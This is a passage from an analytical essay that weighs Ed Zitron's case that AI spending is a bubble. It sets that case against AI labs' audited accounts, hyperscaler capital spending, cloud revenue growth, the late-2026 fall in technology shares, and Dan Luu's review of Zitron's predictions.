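The Fed's $3 trillion is therefore the better number, and it is still alarming, at nearly four times the roughly $800 billion of ordinary debt that Barr expected the seven companies to have by the end of 2026. Smaller developers use the big companies' leases to borrow for construction, and life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of that debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers and their lenders. This supports Zitron's growing worry about the financial system, though exposure does not measure expected losses.

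The danger of the commitments depends on when they come due. Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments, by Zitron's count, but only $213 billion is due within the next year, and its parent earns more than $400 billion a year. Anthropic has much less room. If its $441 billion of firm commitments came due evenly over five years, it would owe $88 billion a year. To keep revenue at about twice its computing costs, as in the second quarter, it would need sales of around $183 billion a year, which is 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. Anthropic has grown by more than that in a single year, but it will still owe the money if growth stalls.

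### Whether the labs lose money on each customer

Zitron long argued that the labs lost money on every sale, in which case growth would not help them. In November 2025 he said on a podcast that OpenAI's cost of doing business was two or three times its revenue, "and that's just the inference."

In June 2026 a source gave Zitron OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times confirmed were genuine. He published the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion. It spent $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue" (the direct cost of serving customers), $19.18 billion on research and development, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion. The net loss was larger, at $38.5 billion, mainly because OpenAI had to revalue its investors' rights before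 it changed its legal structure. That charge should not recur.

Garrison Lovely, in *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* (2026), pointed out that these accounts show a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024. At that margin, a customer who pays $20 costs about $11.50 to serve, leaving $8.50 toward other costs. Each new customer would therefore reduce the loss rather than add to it, as Zitron argues. If its other costs stayed at their 2025 level, OpenAI would break even at about $62 billion of revenue.

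According to Lovely, Zitron responded that the cost of training models should count against the margin. In August Zitron also dismissed "positive gross margins" and the idea that the labs could stop training as "theoretical mantras." Lovely is right that the argument about training costs differs from Zitron's earlier claim, which was explicitly about inference. But it is a reasonable argument about whether OpenAI can ever make a profit. A lab that stopped training would soon lose customers to rivals with better models, so costs other than inference will not stay fixed.

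Lovely's conclusion that the accounts "definitively" show OpenAI earning far more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve is also too strong. In February 2026, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying subscribers. A company can count the cost of serving free users as marketing, since some of them later subscribe. The published figures do not show how OpenAI classified this cost, and the choice greatly affects the margin.

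| What counts as serving users in 2025 | Cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue, as in the accounts | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| Plus marketing payments to Microsoft | $8.0 billion | 39% |
| Plus all other sales and marketing | $13.2 billion | About −1% |
| All inference on Azure, by Zitron's estimate, plus cost of revenue not paid to Microsoft | $14.5 billion | About −11% |

The third row is unlikely, because it would mean that OpenAI spent nothing on advertising or sales staff. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are better evidence. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, of which only $527 million was for sales and marketing. That figure should have been much larger if OpenAI had booked the cost of free users as sales and marketing and Microsoft ran most of the computers.

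The last row comes from a discrepancy in Zitron's own reporting. His earlier leak showed OpenAI spending $8.67 billion on Azure inference in the first nine months of 2025, but the accounts show only $6.05 billion paid to Microsoft as cost of revenue for the whole year. Even if all of the marketing and administrative payments were also for inference, at least $2 billion of the inference spending must have been recorded elsewhere. The obvious place is the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development.

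One innocent explanation for this is that researchers constantly run models to test them and to generate data for training new ones, which counts as inference even though no customer is involved. OpenAI may also have counted some customers' use as research. The figures don't separate the two, although auditors did review the accounts. A positive margin is therefore the most likely reading. Even under the least favorable assumption in the table, inference costs were about equal to OpenAI's revenue, not two or three times as high.

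Zitron's error probably began with his estimate of OpenAI's revenue. In April 2026 he argued that OpenAI was very unlikely to have made $13 billion in 2025 and suggested that both OpenAI and Anthropic were misleading investors. Using leaked Azure figures, he put OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.27 billion. It spent about $5 billion on inference in those months, 2.2 times as much, which matches what he had said on the podcast. Nick Heer, a technology blogger, noted in *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2026) that OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion undercuts the accusation against it. But Heer is wrong that OpenAI's operating loss is shrinking. The loss rose from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $20.92 billion in 2025, although it fell as a share of revenue from 237% to 160%.

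### The labs' latest results

The two labs' finances have since moved apart.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | More than $8 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $1.8 billion |

Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, and its third-quarter figures come from Mowshowitz. In its prospectus, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Almost all of that loss is an accounting charge, recorded because the company's rising value made its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) worth more.

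Anthropic's adjusted profit accounts for training costs, so it meets even the stricter test that Zitron proposed after the OpenAI leak. But it excludes the shares Anthropic gives its employees, which are a real cost to its owners. In August, Zitron wrote that neither lab had worked out its business model. That is still a fair description of OpenAI, which lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in that quarter.

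## Bullish analysts' replies and the results of 2026

Some of Zitron's critics answer him by name, while Wall Street analysts mostly answer the general claim that AI spending is out of control. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) quoted Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, calling the bear thesis "garbage." Thill had told the Financial Times that recent revenue growth justified the spending. His quoted remarks don't mention Zitron.

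The bullish case has five steps:

1. Customers want more computing power than the companies can supply.
2. Customers sign contracts before the companies build the capacity.
3. Cloud revenue is growing faster as new capacity opens.
4. Older businesses, such as advertising, can pay for the building in the meantime.
5. Building too little is a bigger risk than building too much.

The people who make this case often have a financial interest in it. Banks like Jefferies earn fees when companies raise money and investors trade, and asset managers earn more when the shares in their funds rise. But these firms don't all agree. In July 2026 Jefferies warned of "massive capital destruction" in the US as Chinese open-source models gain customers, according to Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026).

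### Demand and contracts

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2026) in February that the buildout was unprecedented but was happening "in conjunction with the growth in demand." In October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending plan from $190 billion in April to $170 billion in October, but it blamed the last $5 billion on late deliveries by suppliers.

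A shortage also raises costs, so it doesn't guarantee a profit. Bisnow's *Wall Street Celebrates Big Tech's AI Growth* reported that Thill told The Wall Street Journal the constraints were good for companies selling "picks and shovels" but not for those assembling the pieces. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its original $190 billion plan to higher component prices, so about 13% of that budget added no computing power.

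Zitron's *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie* calls demand for AI computing "a mirage created by two companies," OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, his *Am I Meant To Be Impressed* estimated that the two labs take up at least 75% of AI computing capacity. His evidence is best for Microsoft. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, when its main suppliers, Microsoft and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, together had about 2.5 gigawatts. That shows that demand is concentrated, but the demand could still be real.

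Contracts are better evidence than a shortage, because a customer who signs one has promised to pay. In April, Google's cloud backlog was $462 billion, and the company expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within 24 months, according to UncoverAlpha's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta Q1 earnings*. That averages at least $115 billion a year, compared with the $80 billion a year the cloud business was bringing in at the time.

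Zitron replies that about half of the backlog at Amazon, Google and Microsoft comes from the two labs. Anthropic's $200 billion deal was more than 40% of Google's backlog. By December Zitron was citing more than $1 trillion in backlog from the labs at those three companies and Oracle. He is right that a commitment from a lab that needs investors' money is less secure than one from a profitable bank.

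But Google's revenue over the next two years depends less on that deal than its share of the backlog suggests. The deal runs for five years from 2027, so if the payments are spread evenly, only about $50 billion falls within the 24 months. That leaves roughly $180 billion from other contracts, or $90 billion a year, which is more than the cloud business was earning in April.

Meta differs because it rents out little computing power and has no comparable backlog. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* (2026) contrasts building to fulfil a contract with building on a thesis, and Meta is doing the second. In October it told investors that Muse, its family of AI models, was very expensive to run and would become profitable once it was more than ten times as efficient and its revenue had grown.

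### Cloud growth

Amazon, Google and Microsoft had combined cloud revenue of $84.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the asset manager Robeco's *Hyper-scalers accelerate* (2026). Revenue grew 39% from a year earlier, compared with 33% growth in the previous quarter.

These figures allow a rough test of Thill's claim that the growth justifies the spending. The increase is about $24 billion a quarter, or $95 billion a year, and the three companies spent about $340 billion on capex in 2025. If the extra revenue lasted six years, it would total $570 billion. That would cover the capex if electricity, staff and other running costs took no more than about 40% of the extra revenue.

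So Thill's claim is plausible, but the calculation attributes all the growth in cloud revenue to AI spending and assumes customers keep paying for six years. On the other hand, much of the equipment bought in 2025 was not yet bringing in revenue.

Zitron objects to comparing revenue with the same quarter a year before, because this can hide a recent slowdown. In May he wrote that Google Cloud had grown by 12% in the first quarter of 2026, down from 14.2% in the quarter before. He seems to have divided each increase by the later quarter's revenue instead of the earlier one's. The correct figures are 13.4% and 16.6%, so growth had still slowed.

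The slowdown didn't last. According to Chittum, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which puts its quarterly revenue above $30 billion. It therefore grew by about 23% a quarter from the first quarter to the third. Azure's revenue rose 48% over the year.

Zitron attributes Google's growth to Anthropic because Google Cloud's revenue jumped in the same quarters as Anthropic's. The timing fits, and Anthropic is clearly a large customer. But he also notes that Google Cloud includes office software whose price Google raised twice in 2025, so Anthropic can't account for all of the growth. Some of the recent growth may also not continue, because Google is paid only once for chips it sells but repeatedly for chips it rents out.

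Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue in five to ten years. AWS was bringing in about $150 billion a year in early 2026, so reaching $1 trillion would take annual growth of 21% over ten years or 46% over five. AWS grew by 28% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so the ten-year target looks possible, but the five-year one would require much faster growth.

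### Paying for the building

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. That is almost as much as they spent in all of 2024.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Planned capex for 2026 | Free cash flow in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | About $220 billion | Negative |
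| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About +30% | $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion | Negative |

Their combined free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Negative free cash flow is normal while a company is building, and Google's figure also reflected a European fine and a stock of chips it planned to sell. But the companies say they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total could reach $1 trillion. To pay for that without borrowing or drawing on savings, they would need roughly $200 billion more cash from their operations than in 2026.

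After the first-quarter results, Janus Henderson's *What to glean from Big Tech's Q1 earnings* argued that AI was already helping the companies' older businesses by improving advertising and increasing the use of search. The asset manager thought this answered the fear that AI spending would crowd out profits elsewhere. But growth in Google's search revenue then slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and some investors worry that AI is taking Google's customers. Amazon's advertising business also grew 12%, less than analysts expected.

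Reported profits can also overstate the companies' ability to pay for data centers. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded $36.8 billion of gains on its investments, mostly because its stake in Anthropic rose in value, according to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026). Its net income was $62.6 billion. Alphabet cannot use the gain on its Anthropic stake to pay for a data center unless it sells some of the stake or borrows against it.

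Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan." He said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that this was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. This argument is the last step of the bullish case and the hardest to test. A company that builds too little may lose customers to its rivals for good. If it builds too much, it can fill the space later, but unused chips lose value in the meantime. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went into data centers, which can last for decades, and the other 65% went into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years.

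Even if each company is right to fear falling behind, the four together can build too much, because they may all be building for the same customers. Jefferies' warning about Chinese models points to another risk. If cheap models push down the price of AI, a company could fill its data centers and still not earn back their cost.

### Zitron's figure of $800–900 billion

In May Zitron wrote that analysts expected Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to spend between $800 billion and $900 billion on AI capex in 2026. The companies' own plans totaled roughly $710 billion at the time and $720–740 billion in October, so his figure was at least 8% too high. *AI Is Too Expensive*, another of his newsletters from that month, gives "$700 billion or so."

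He probably took the higher range from analysts who counted more companies. Particle.news' *Wall Street Lifts AI Capex Outlook to $1 Trillion* (2026) gave the same range for hyperscalers in general and also reported a Bank of America tally of $710 billion for the four. Robeco's estimate of $840 billion covers cloud and data center operators worldwide.

Leases could also raise the total. Amazon's planned $220 billion covers only cash spending, not equipment it acquires through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Moody's counted $662 billion of data center leases that hyperscalers had signed but that had not begun, according to om.co. No capex figure includes those leases. But Zitron doesn't mention adding leases, and adding all $662 billion would take the total far above his range.

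His forecast of more than $1 trillion for 2027 is close to the consensus. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts expected spending at about $1.1 trillion that year and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the three years after. So analysts expect growth to stop after 2027 but don't expect the cutback Zitron predicts.

### The fall in AI shares

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported third-quarter results. The drop erased about $500 billion of market value and made it the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its report, while Microsoft's rose about 4%.

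The wider market followed in November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5 and closed about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. By December 4 the Nasdaq had fallen slightly further, Xinhua reported.

A few weeks before the November drop, Zitron (2026) warned in *AI Had Better Work Out* that much of the market depended on AI. He calculated that nine companies, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, made up 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies. The drop supports his view that doubts about AI could hurt ordinary shareholders.

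A share price reflects what investors expect, so it can fall because they expected too much, even if the data centers make money. Alphabet's shares had their worst day just after its cloud revenue had more than doubled, partly because its search business had disappointed investors. Similarly, in the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq 100 fell 77% from its peak and many companies failed, but the internet still became as important as its supporters had hoped.

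Falling share prices can still make the investment less likely to pay off by making it harder to raise money. That matters little to Microsoft, which still has cash left over after its capital spending, but it could be serious for OpenAI, which needs investors to cover its losses.

### Better products and more users

Premise 4 has held up worst. Zitron wrote in 2024 that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing," and in 2025 that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, would never work. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

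Software can catch many of the models' failures, so failing half the time is weaker support for Zitron's complaint that they are unreliable than it sounds. For example, a programmer can have a model rewrite its code until it passes a set of tests, as Luu was already recommending in 2024. This works less well for tasks where nobody can easily check the answer.

Many people use AI products. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. But most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so these numbers are much stronger evidence against the claim that nobody wants AI than against the claim that it earns too little.

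The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) replies to Zitron directly. It argues that his 2024 case was reasonable because it depended on whether the models would improve, but that they have since improved. By its estimate, work at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, now costs about a thousandth of what it did when that model came out. It accuses Zitron of turning to allegations of fraud as the economic case became harder to make.

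The magazine also finds two of his arguments hard to reconcile. He says the companies are building too much and that many of their data centers are late or cancelled. If construction falls behind, there should be less unused capacity. That is a fair point about cancelled projects, but a late data center can be expensive if the company has already bought the chips and they are losing value in storage.

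Even so, The Argument grants that coding alone probably can't justify the planned construction unless AI keeps improving. It estimates that American software engineers and testers earn a total of about $250 billion a year. JPMorgan thought AI would need $650 billion in yearly revenue to give investors a modest return, so revenue equal to all of those salaries would still fall short. Programmers in other countries would add to the market, but AI would still need large markets beyond programming.

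### Dan Luu's review of Zitron's predictions

Luu checked how Zitron's forecasts had turned out. He had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed predictions that nobody could test or that were almost bound to come true. He concluded that Zitron had been wrong about nearly everything that could yet be judged.

Zitron was clearly wrong on several points. He called Google's target of 500 million Gemini users "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired," but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. He thought Cursor, an AI coding company, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company." Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

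Luu also cites an error that directly affects the financial argument. Zitron had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion in a spreadsheet and suggested that something was wrong with the company's own figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet and found that it left out ten days in February, counted ten days in March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. Correcting the dates removed the discrepancy.

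Luu defends Zitron on one point. A Reddit user had counted OpenAI's survival as a failed prediction by Zitron, who had supposedly said it would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had actually said OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Luu did not score this prediction because a company with large losses has few other choices.

The review has limits, some of which Luu admits. He says it almost certainly contains errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably been writing about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. He is also more interested in what AI can do than in which companies make money. ChatGPT chose the predictions, so they are not a random sample of Zitron's forecasts. A review of past forecasts also can't settle Zitron's main prediction, that the companies will eventually cut back, because he gives no firm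 date for it.

When Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been*. He also said large language models, without the "insane financialization," were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. OpenAI and Anthropic took in $26.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or $107 billion a year at that rate. If Zitron is right, more than 70% of those sales would disappear without investors' support. That is hard to believe of Anthropic, whose customers already pay it more than it spends on computing.
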